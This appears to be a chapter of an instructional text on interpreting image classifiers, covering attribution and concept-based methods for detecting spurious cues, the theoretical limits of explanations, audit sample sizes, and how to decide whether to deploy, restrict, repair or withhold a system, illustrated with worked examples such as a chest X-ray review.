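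The researchers used both methods on a photograph of a safe with a watermark across its centre. Images that strongly activated the relevant filters suggested that the filters detected white strokes, while images in which the filters contributed most showed written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant filters one after another reduced the network's confidence, but the filters were not decisive, so the network also used other evidence. This test covered only one photograph, but a search for other classes that used one of these filters found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Some of these watermarks were hard to see with the naked eye. A reviewer who finds a cue in one class can use the same kind of search to look for it in others.

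They also tested CRP on a known cue, a thick black border. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use the border, and asked people whether the border had affected the model's prediction.

| Explanation | Noticed the border's effect when there was one | Correctly said there was none |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

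CRP was the most useful method, even though participants found it the least clear. They knew which cue to look for. If one in ten explanations came from a model that used the border, a false-alarm rate of 27.4% would mean that only about 27% of the "yes" answers were right.

### Discovering concepts without a list

A network may represent more features than it has units by using overlapping directions, so a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from z. Apart from constants, the calculation is

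z = max(0, Eh), ĥ = Dz,

where training chooses the weights E and D to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zₖ|. The term with λ penalises using many features. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder can reconstruct them exactly with 1.2 of the feature (1, 0) and 1.6 of the feature (0, 1), for a penalty of 2.8λ. It can also use 2.0 of the feature (0.6, 0.8), for a penalty of 2.0λ. The penalty therefore favours describing the image with one feature instead of two.

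Sparse autoencoders find features without anyone listing the concepts first, so a feature could turn out to represent a source tag. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that features from DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, gave competitive results on images unlike those in training. This suggests that the features contain useful information, but not that they include every cue a classifier uses. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test with controlled experiments. Such tests are needed because, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the images that activate a feature most strongly may look alike even if the feature has no effect on the model's decisions.

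*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents a method that automates much of the work of finding out what thousands of features mean. SemanticLens uses a foundation model to represent each neuron's meaning as a vector, which makes the whole network searchable. A deployer could look for neurons close in meaning to "text" or "hospital tag" and trace them to training images and predictions. The search can miss a cue that the foundation model represents poorly.

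### Concept circuits of vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them in each layer. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) map how concepts in one layer influence concepts in later layers. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reproduces part of each layer's calculation using features from that layer and earlier ones.

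The transcoder's weights are the same for all images. The raw weight w between feature s and a later feature t measures how far the output of s points in the direction that activates t. Unrelated features can have a large raw weight by accident, so the researchers multiply it by how often both are active:

ŵ = P(s and t both active) × w.

A raw weight of 2.0 between features active together 1% of the time becomes 0.02, while a raw weight of 0.5 between features active together 40% of the time becomes 0.20.

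To check these weights, they replaced the ten highest-ranked concepts for a class with their average activations and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes.

| Concepts replaced | CLIP | DINO | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by ŵ | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-occurrence | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

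Replacing the concepts that had the highest ŵ reduced accuracy most in all three models. This is good evidence that they matter to the decisions, but it does not show which of them are spurious.

Chen and colleagues flag concepts that have a high weight but rarely occur with the class. They call concepts with high weight and high co-occurrence causal, and those with low weight and high co-occurrence non-discriminative. The rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", which earlier work had also identified. They show only these two classes and report no count of missed cues or false alarms.

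The rule would also fail on the snow classifier. Snow appears in 95% of the collection's wolf photographs, so the rule would classify it as causal. The researchers try to avoid this by combining images of the class from three collections, which helps only if the cue is less common in the others. False alarms are likely too, because accidental interference can also produce a large raw weight between features that rarely occur together. Multiplying by co-occurrence reduces the interference but also lowers the weight of a rare cue.

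The researchers also tested whether they could stop a model from relying on a known spurious cue. In the waterbird collection, they identified the concepts CLIP used on water backgrounds and those it used on land, and replaced every concept that appeared in only one of the two sets. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. Replacing the same number of random concepts lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land to 0.22, so the choice of concepts mattered. But the researchers had to know the backgrounds in advance, so the experiment does not test whether spurious cues can be discovered automatically. They also report no accuracy for birds over water, where removing background concepts could have lowered it.

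### Joining local, global and mechanistic explanations

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) connects the explanation of one image, the concepts found across images, and the steps between layers. Its basic unit is the list of all activations at one position in a layer, paired with a map of the pixels that produced it. Similar lists from many images form a concept, and their maps show what evidence they share.

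Each layer of a transformer mixes information from the whole image, so a feature may be most active far from its evidence. These maps locate that evidence, which helps correct the common mistake of interpreting a feature by its most active patches alone. In one image, a feature labelled "despair" was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, while its map highlighted spilled pills. A reviewer who looked only at the most active patch might conclude that the feature detects the background. Another feature's most active patches seemed to have nothing in common, but its maps highlighted examples of the number three: three round objects, two dogs and a person, and the digit 3 on a ball.

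A broader test supports the maps. The researchers added patches to a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly each feature became active again. Features generally recovered faster when the maps determined the order than when the most active patches came first.

To link concepts across layers, the researchers represent each layer's activations as a sum of a few concepts and use integrated gradients to calculate how much each one contributes to a concept in a later layer. On 100 ImageNet images, removing concepts in order of contribution weakened the later concept faster than removing them in the orders given by other attribution methods. This is evidence about links inside the network, but it doesn't show whether the graph would reveal a spurious cue, because the researchers did not plant one and check.

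The diagnoses of mistakes rest on two examples. In the first, a network called a tiger cat a boxer dog, and the graph showed one chain of concepts leading from the upper part of the image to "boxer" and another from the lower part to "tiger cat". In the second, tiny deliberate changes to an image made a network call a border collie a sea slug, and the graph traced the error partly to a concept for black and white stripes. Both accounts are useful hypotheses, but Kim, Han and Kwak do not claim that their method formally identifies causes.

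They also measured how much of the activations a list of concepts leaves out, by dividing the size of the reconstruction error by the size of the original activations. Replacing everything with zeros would score 1. Their sparse autoencoders scored between 1.25 and 1.90 in six of the eight layers tested, which is worse than zeros, while a simpler clustering method scored between 0.37 and 0.69 in those layers. Better training might have improved the autoencoders, but a deployer should check this error before assuming that a list of concepts is complete, because a spurious cue could be in the part that the concepts fail to reconstruct.

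### Errors in naming concepts

A name based on a unit's top images can fit only some of its uses. In the network that recognised the safe, the filter that responded to watermarks also helped recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Calling it a watermark filter would make the puma classifier look faulty, and switching it off could make that classifier worse. Gathering example images separately for each class makes these uses easier to see.

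Several units can also share one concept. At least six filters contributed to the watermark on the safe. If each accounts for 5% of the relevance, a table of single units could rank all six below a legitimate concept with 10%, even though together they give the watermark 30%. A deployer should therefore group units with similar uses before ranking them, but the button filters show that similar activations alone do not justify merging units.

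Another model can write the names, but it adds errors of its own. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) compared tools that describe a classifier's classes in words. They built descriptions from CLIP-Dissect, which names individual units, and measured how close in meaning these were to the true class names. The similarity was 0.77 for a convolutional network and 0.27 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. A tool that works on one kind of network may therefore give poor names on another. The measure also rewards names that resemble the class, so if a classifier recognised wolves by a watermark, the accurate name "watermark" would score worse than "wolf".

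UNBOX needs only output probabilities, so a deployer could use it on a purchased system whose units are hidden. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns its probability for the chosen class. Language models then revise the description for up to 1,000 rounds. On the waterbird collection, the most frequent words included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds, which matches the known background cue. But the generator may draw ducks on water even when the description does not mention water, so the frequency of "water" could partly reflect the generator rather than the classifier.

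A deployer can check the name given to a unit by adding the named property to images that lack it and recording both the unit's activation and the model's decision. If adding a watermark changes neither, the name "watermark" is probably wrong. If it activates the unit but doesn't change the decisions, the model detects the watermark but doesn't depend on it for those images. If it changes the decisions but not the unit's activation, the model uses the watermark through other units, and the deployer has to look for those as well.

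## How far a combined picture can be trusted

A summary can be wrong about the model even if every local explanation in it is correct. Each explanation holds only near its own input, which Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate with a straight line that follows a curved decision boundary closely at one point but not elsewhere. Features can also interact, so the effect of one depends on another. The sample of explained inputs may also leave out conditions that will occur in use.

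### When an effect reverses

Consider an invented wildlife camera that takes colour photographs by day and infrared photographs at night. The classifier gives these wolf probabilities:

| | Snow, grey coat | Snow, other coat | Bare ground, grey coat | Bare ground, other coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Night | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

By day, snow adds 0.6 to the probability and a grey coat adds 0.2. At night, each subtracts the same amount instead. A local explanation that reports these effects is correct for the photograph it explains. But if the sample contains equal numbers of all eight kinds of photograph, both average effects are 0, and the best summary that adds up one number per feature gives 0.5 for every photograph. Averaging absolute values would preserve the sizes of the effects but not their direction.

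If 90% of the photographs come from daytime, the average effects are 0.48 for snow and 0.16 for a grey coat. A summary based on these averages labels every animal in snow a wolf and every other animal a husky. It agrees with the classifier on all the daytime photographs and none of the night ones, so its fidelity is 90%. If the sample contained only daytime photographs, the summary's fidelity would be 100%, and a deployer who planned to use the system at night could not tell from the data that the summary fails there.

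*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar loss of direction when scores for features inside a language model were averaged. On 100 sentences, SHAP scores for the individual sentence predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did. They ranked features by importance better only when the comparison included features that were inactive in the sentence.

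One remedy is to average within parts of the data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) divides the input space into cells and gives each observation the feature importance calculated for its cell. If day and night photographs were in separate cells, snow would have an effect of +0.6 in one and −0.6 in the other. Dividing the photographs by coat colour instead would still hide the reversal.

### A score of zero for a feature that matters

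A feature can even have a SHAP value of zero for every decision in the data although the model depends on it. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, trace this to inputs that SHAP constructs but the data do not contain. A second invented classifier shows how it happens:

| | No watermark | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1 | 0.7 |
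| Night | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Half of the collection is daytime photographs without a watermark, and the other half is night photographs with one. For a daytime photograph, fixing the absence of the watermark first raises the average wolf probability from 0.2 to 0.5. Fixing it after the time of day lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1. These changes cancel, so the watermark's SHAP value is 0, as it is for the night photographs. Yet if another camera adds the watermark to a daytime photograph, the wolf probability rises from 0.1 to 0.7.

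Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating and averaging the absolute SHAP values. Shuffling creates the missing combinations, and the watermark's average in this example becomes 0.15. They prove that a small average calculated this way does justify discarding a feature. The method suits data in tables, but shuffling each pixel of a photograph separately would produce noise, so for photographs the deployer would need named features that she can edit into the images.

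### How many decisions an audit needs

A deployer who buys a system may also have to rely on the vendor's explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how much data an auditor would need to check the explanations without trusting the vendor. The auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from the data distribution, the model's decision on each, and an explanation of each decision. She cannot choose the inputs or look inside the model.

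In this setting, an explanation of the decision on input x consists of a region R around x and a simple classifier g that should match the model f within that region. For the method Anchors, for example, the region is a box in which the model nearly always gives the same answer. The auditor wants to estimate how often g is wrong:

local loss = P[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ lies in R ].

She chooses a threshold γ, such as 0.1, and estimates the share of inputs whose local loss is at least γ. Averaging the losses would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

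The number of inputs she needs depends mainly on the locality λ, which is the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. To check an explanation, she needs other inputs inside its region. The lower bound states that if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

then for any auditing method there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3. Here c₀ and c₁ are constants, and ε is the larger of two tolerances, ε₁ for error in the threshold and ε₂ for error in the estimated share. For small tolerances, the required number of inputs therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

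The upper bound comes from a method that splits the inputs in two and uses one half to check the explanations of the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this method needs

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

inputs. With γ and both tolerances at 0.1, this is about a million inputs for λ = 0.01 and 100 million for λ = 0.0001.

Regions can easily be much smaller than that when there are many features. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a region with sides of length 0.1 fills 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, of the cube, so a million random queries would land in it 0.0001 times on average. In two dimensions, the average would be 10,000. A global picture built from a thousand explanations, each valid in a region of this size, would cover at most one ten-millionth of the ten-dimensional cube.

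Real photographs are not spread evenly over a cube, and λ accounts for this because it measures probability, not volume. Even so, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple case in which λ must be tiny. The data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, which is about 1 input in 20,000 when d = 10.

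They expect regions for image explanations to be extremely small too, because an attribution map is so specific to its image that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on another natural photograph. This is plausible, but they argue it from published examples rather than measurements. Their framework also excludes Shapley values, which do not come with a region. Passing such an audit would be only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead in other ways.

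Despite the theorem, a deployer can check explanations if she can submit her own images. She can make variations of one photograph that fall inside the stated region, instead of waiting for random photographs to land there. But this measures the local loss on artificial images rather than on those the system will receive in use, and it covers only one region at a time.

### When the explanations are truthful

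Audits can require far fewer queries when the auditor trusts the explanations, chooses her own queries and asks a narrower question. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider whether changing one feature alone can ever change the model's decision. The auditor knows what kind of model it is, and the provider answers each query with a truthful decision and explanation.

One counterfactual explanation is enough to show which features a linear classifier uses, because the shortest path from an input to the boundary runs in the direction of the classifier's weights. If the closest input with a different label differs in the amount of snow and the coat colour but has the same watermark, the watermark's weight must be zero.

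For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of conditions that led to the decision. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were much lower:

| Data | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Land cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
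| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Anchors, too, help more in typical use than in the worst case. They can be truthful and still add no information beyond the model's answers, but with typical anchors, learning a linear classifier on the income data took less than half as many queries as without them. These results are encouraging for simple models of tabular data, but they don't extend to image networks, which are neither linear models nor small trees.

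The advantage of having explanations also depends on whether the auditor can trust them. If the vendor gives correct decisions but may invent the explanations, checking an anchor's stated precision to within 5 percentage points takes about 738 samples at 95% confidence. Without explanations, the auditor could test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected feature. If 5% of such pairs receive different decisions, testing 59 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors when the vendor is likely to lie. If the vendor answers every query with a model other than the one it deploys, no number of queries will reveal the substitution.

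### The impossibility theorems

Truthful explanations can still fail to answer the reviewer's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** as described for integrated gradients, the scores add up to the model's output minus its (average) baseline output.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

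SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem concerns a reviewer who uses a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of the model near an input, such as "small changes to this feature affect the output" and "they do not". However she interprets the score,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where each term is her lowest chance of being right over all models that fit one of the two descriptions. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

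The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the range the reviewer is asking about. Second, the possible models include functions made of straight pieces that show the behaviour in question near the input and behave in many different ways elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

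The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the feature any desired score. For example, a model's only input might be the opacity of a watermark, which is 0.6 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline.

| Model | Output at opacity 0 | Output at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6 |
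| C | 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same score, although small changes in opacity affect only B. Models B and C behave identically near the photograph but have different scores.

For this one-feature model, the score correctly measures what happens if someone removes the watermark completely. Deployers often want to know the effect of removing a cue completely, and the theorem doesn't cover that question when the baseline is a single image without the cue. But with more features, interactions can make the score misleading even for complete removal, as in the example where the watermark's SHAP value was 0.

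The theorem also concerns the worst model in a class, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if the output was sensitive to the feature and if raising the feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

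The image result is less relevant to a deployment review than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel, and slightly changing one pixel is very different from removing a hospital tag. The experiment gives good reason not to interpret single pixels, but it doesn't measure how well maps identify larger cues.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), reaches a related conclusion by examining which models remain possible after someone reads an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity means how well models in the set can fit random labels. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The analysis concerns tabular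 data, and an explanation that is uninformative in this sense might still help answer one particular question.

### Uses that remain

Several uses of explanations remain valid despite these theorems. Attributions accurately describe a linear model, and the gradient correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature matters. Günther and colleagues show that explanations become informative if the model is known to be simple or to change slowly, or if the explanation comes with an assurance that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. A deployer could ask a vendor for such an assurance with each explanation.

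Running the model repeatedly also works. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that samples n values of a feature and reports sensitivity if any of them changes the output by more than ε. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the size of the range tested and L limits how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the test needs roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. An intervention test is much cheaper because it tries one specific change, but it can miss an effect that a different change would reveal.

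Explanations are also still useful for raising suspicions that can then be tested. Maps revealed the horse tag and the padding around aeroplanes, and the researchers then confirmed both by editing images. None of the theorems rules out using explanations this way.

### When methods disagree

Reviewers who use more than one method will often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers used the interviewees' descriptions of disagreement to develop six measures of it. In this invented example, method A ranks snow (+) first, coat (+) second and muzzle (−) third. Method B's top three are snow (+), muzzle (+) and fence (+), with the coat fourth.

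| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top three features in common | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | share in common and in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share in common and with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share in common with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | order of snow, coat and muzzle | 0.5 |
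| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs among those three in the same order | 2/3 |

The two methods agree about snow, but one counts the muzzle as evidence for "wolf" and the other as evidence against it. A reviewer who compared only the lists of top features would miss this.

On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The high correlation is weak evidence that either method is right, because both hide regions and fit a linear model to the results. The low correlation may overstate the disagreement, since two maps can both highlight the snow but rank its pixels differently. A reviewer should add up the scores within each region before comparing pixel maps.

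Training can also produce agreement between explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something the developer can control while training the model. A deployer should therefore ask whether a vendor trained for agreement before taking it as evidence.

When Krishna and colleagues asked people how they would choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or amounted to "I don't know". Standard measures of faithfulness may not settle the choice either, because they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). One such measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the output falls when the highlighted features are removed, and should be high. Another, sufficiency,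 is how far it falls when only those features remain, and should be low.

For example, suppose a model gives a wolf photograph a probability of 0.9. It gives 0.5 with only the snow visible and 0.3 with only the muzzle visible. It gives 0.8 with the snow hidden and 0.6 with the muzzle hidden. An explanation that highlights the snow has better sufficiency (a drop of 0.4 against 0.6), but one that highlights the muzzle has better comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.3 against 0.1). The reviewer has to decide whether she wants to know which parts of the image are enough for the prediction or which parts are needed for it.

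### Checking a summary

A reviewer can test a summary by using it to predict decisions that played no part in making it.

1. Turn the summary into a rule that gives an answer for every decision it covers, and write it down before collecting new data.
2. Apply the rule to new photographs from every place and condition of intended use, and compare its answers with the model's, not with the true labels. Count the agreement separately for each condition, such as day and night.
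3. Compare the result with a trivial rule. If the model answers "husky" for 264 of 300 photographs, always predicting "husky" agrees with it 88% of the time, so a summary that reaches 90% has added little.
4. Make the summary again from a new sample with the same method. If its main features change, the first sample was too small or omitted something.
5. Make it again from the original sample with a different kind of method, such as LRP after LIME. If the two summaries disagree about a cue, an intervention test can show whether the model relies on it.
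6. Report how many decisions the summary leaves uncovered, and where they came from.

The reviewer should also repeat these checks whenever the developers retrain the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report that retraining made feature rankings unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets, and attribute the instability to correlated features. Either ranking may be correct for its own model, since one version may rely on snow and the next on the pale sky that usually accompanies it. The paper recommends averaging each feature's SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models, but the average may not describe the one model that a deployer has to judge and use.

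A high fidelity score can look less impressive once the uncovered decisions are counted. If a summary covers 920 of 1,000 new decisions and agrees with the model on 902 of those, its fidelity is 98%, but the reviewer has confirmed the summary's account of only 90.2% of all the decisions. If 60 of the 80 uncovered photographs came from night cameras, she should report that fact next to the 98% and read the explanations for those photographs individually.

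## Deciding to deploy, restrict, repair or withhold

At the end of a review, the deployer has the system's held-out accuracy, the suspicions raised by the explanations, and the results of the follow-up tests. The deployer then applies a decision rule to these results to choose whether to deploy, restrict, repair or withhold the system.

| Outcome | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Deploy | No tested cue changes more decisions than the limit allows, and accuracy holds up in places that supplied no training images |
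| Restrict | The system passes on new images from stated conditions, such as one hospital or daytime only, and staff can tell when those conditions no longer hold |
| Repair | An intervention test has confirmed a cue, and the developers have images in which the cue and the label disagree, or can make them |
| Withhold | The system exceeds a limit, or there is too little evidence to tell whether it does |

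Deploying a system needs the most evidence and withholding it the least. A system under repair also stays out of use until it passes a new test. Restriction is harder to enforce than it looks, because a rule such as "only X-rays without a printed tag" works only if someone removes the tagged X-rays before they reach the system.

### Fixing the limits first

The deployer should write down the limits before anyone reads an explanation, because people can make almost any result look acceptable afterwards by choosing what to compare it with. Suppose 120 images in a sample of 2,000 contain a cue, and removing it changes the decision on 78 of them. Someone who wants to deploy the system can report that the cue changes 3.9% of all decisions, while someone who doesn't can report that it changes 65% of decisions on images that contain it. Both figures are correct, so the deployer should specify which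 images a limit of "10% changed decisions" refers to.

The rule should also specify how to treat the margin of error. A cautious version passes a system only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the limit. If adding a cue to 100 images changes 4 decisions, the true share of decisions it changes could be as high as 9.9%, so the system just passes a limit of 10%. With 5 changes, the share could be as high as 11.3%, and the system fails. A deployer who wants the result to depend less on a single decision has to test more images.

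The limit itself should depend on the harm. The expected number of false alarms from a cue is roughly

(images without the disease) × (share of them with the cue) × (spurious score),

where the spurious score is the share of cue-free images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added. A hospital that takes 20,000 X-rays of healthy lungs a year and prints a tag on 5% of them would get about 100 false alarms from a score of 0.10 and 580 from a score of 0.58. If the hospital can't tolerate 100, its limit should be lower than 10%.

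### When a review finds nothing

Finding no spurious cue is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose 30% of systems like the one under review rely on a harmful cue, and a review finds the cue in 60% of those. If the review finds nothing, the chance that the system relies on such a cue falls only from 30% to 15%. If reviews find that kind of cue just 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 28%, so the deployer has learned almost nothing about it.

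Attribution maps can miss cues that have no specific location in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. A map can't highlight contrast as a region, so a reviewer who sees the lungs highlighted may conclude that the model is sound. The researchers propose training separate models to detect such shortcuts. Whatever the maps look like, a deployer can also change the contrast and sharpness of some images and count how many decisions change.

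If reviewers find no spurious cues, their report should list the cues they tested and the smallest effect each test could have detected, so that readers can compare the result with a limit.

### A chest X-ray review

In this invented example, a hospital is considering a system that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 93% accuracy on held-out images. Before reading any explanations, the deployer sets two limits. Adding or removing a suspected cue may change the decision on at most 10% of the images tested, and accuracy at another hospital may be at most two percentage points below 93%.

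The deployer makes attribution maps for 2,000 decisions and uses SpRAy to cluster similar maps. One cluster contains 120 decisions, all "pneumonia", and each map highlights a small printed tag. No other image in the sample has the tag. Since maps often highlight sharp-edged objects that a model does not use, the deployer tests directly whether the model uses the tag.

| Test | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
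| Remove the tag from the 120 images | 78 decisions change (65%, margin 8.5 points) | 10% |
| Add the tag to 400 tag-free images classified as negative | 232 decisions change (58%, margin 4.8 points) | 10% |
| Measure accuracy at another hospital | 84%, a fall of 9 points | 2 points |

The system far exceeds both limits, so the deployer withholds it and sends it back for repair. Restricting it to the first hospital would not help, because the tag is in use there. Any healthy patient whose X-ray carried the tag would have more than a 50% chance of a false alarm.

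The results also suggest that the tag does not explain the whole 9-point fall. If the other hospital prints no tags, the missing tag can account for at most 3.9 of those points, or 78 of every 2,000 decisions. False alarms from the tag could explain the entire fall only if about 16% of all images there were tagged X-rays of patients without pneumonia. The deployer can check this by counting tags. If there are few, the developers have to look for a second cue or a difference between the two hospitals' patients.

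Covering the tag on every image would be an easy repair, but it would not teach the system anything about lungs. In the worst case, if all 78 changed decisions had been correct only because of the tag, accuracy at the first hospital would fall to 89.1%.

After the repair, the deployer repeats both tests on new images. If the developers used the second hospital's images to choose the repair, those images are no longer new, and the accuracy test needs images from a third hospital. Even if accuracy were exactly 93% at both the first and third hospitals, the deployer would need about 910 images from the third, alongside the 2,000 from the first, to reduce the margin of error on the difference to two percentage points.

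Suppose the tag now changes 14 of 400 decisions (3.5%), and accuracy is 91% at the first hospital and 87% at the third. The repair has dealt with the tag, but the system still fails the accuracy limit. The deployer could restrict it to the first hospital if 91% is good enough for the work there and someone repeats the tests when the hospital changes its scanners.

### Which repairs work

Most repair methods start from groups, each a combination of class and cue, such as "pneumonia without a tag". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five methods on the image collections described earlier, in which the cue nearly always matched the class.

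- **Deep feature reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer of the network, on a small set with equal numbers from every group.
- **Group DRO**, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high losses.
- **P-ClArC** finds the direction that represents the cue in one layer, much as TCAV does, and sets every image to the same value along it. If the direction v has length 1, the activations a become a − v(v · a) + v(v · z), where z is the average for images without the cue.
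- **RR-ClArC** uses the same kind of direction but retrains the network with a penalty, λ(∇f · v)², on how strongly the output f responds to it.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** makes counterfactual images and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. A husky on added snow that the model now calls a wolf would join as a husky.

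The researchers measured average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. The table summarises the nine datasets, and the four methods that need group labels were given correct ones.

| Method | Mean over the nine datasets | Smallest and largest change, in points | Datasets where it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | | |
| DFR | 68.8% | −1.2 to +10.2 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | +0.3 to +17.3 | 0 |
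| P-ClArC | 75.2% | +0.9 to +27.5 | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | −0.3 to +28.5 | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 0 to +43.4 | 6 |

CFKD helped most on the artificial squares with the symmetric cue, where it raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. The next best method reached 79.6%. CFKD was also the only method that helped much when the classifier had to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. But on one version of the lymph tissue images it gained nothing, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers examined the edited images but could not work out why.

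CFKD probably had an advantage that a deployer would not have, because its teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. The method generated four edited images for each original, so an expert would have to judge about 4,000 images for a collection of 1,000. DFR's inventors recommend using fresh images, but here it had to reuse training images that the network had usually already learned to classify perfectly. Both researchers had also co-written earlier work on CFKD. The ranking is useful evidence about small, heavily biased collections, but I would want an independent team to repeat the comparison before treating CFKD as the default.

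The data can also rule out some methods. In the COVID-19 collections that DeGrave and colleagues studied, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. Two combinations of label and source therefore have no examples, so Group DRO and DFR, which need examples of every combination, cannot be used. Methods that remove information about the source from a model also fail, because they remove all information about the disease label with it. CFKD can create the missing combinations if its image generator is good enough and the teacher can judge the results.

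A successful repair may lower average accuracy on held-out images. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives results for a method that trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. On the waterbird images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%. On photographs of faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1% and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%. A deployer who chose between the original and repaired models by average accuracy would pick the faulty original in both cases.

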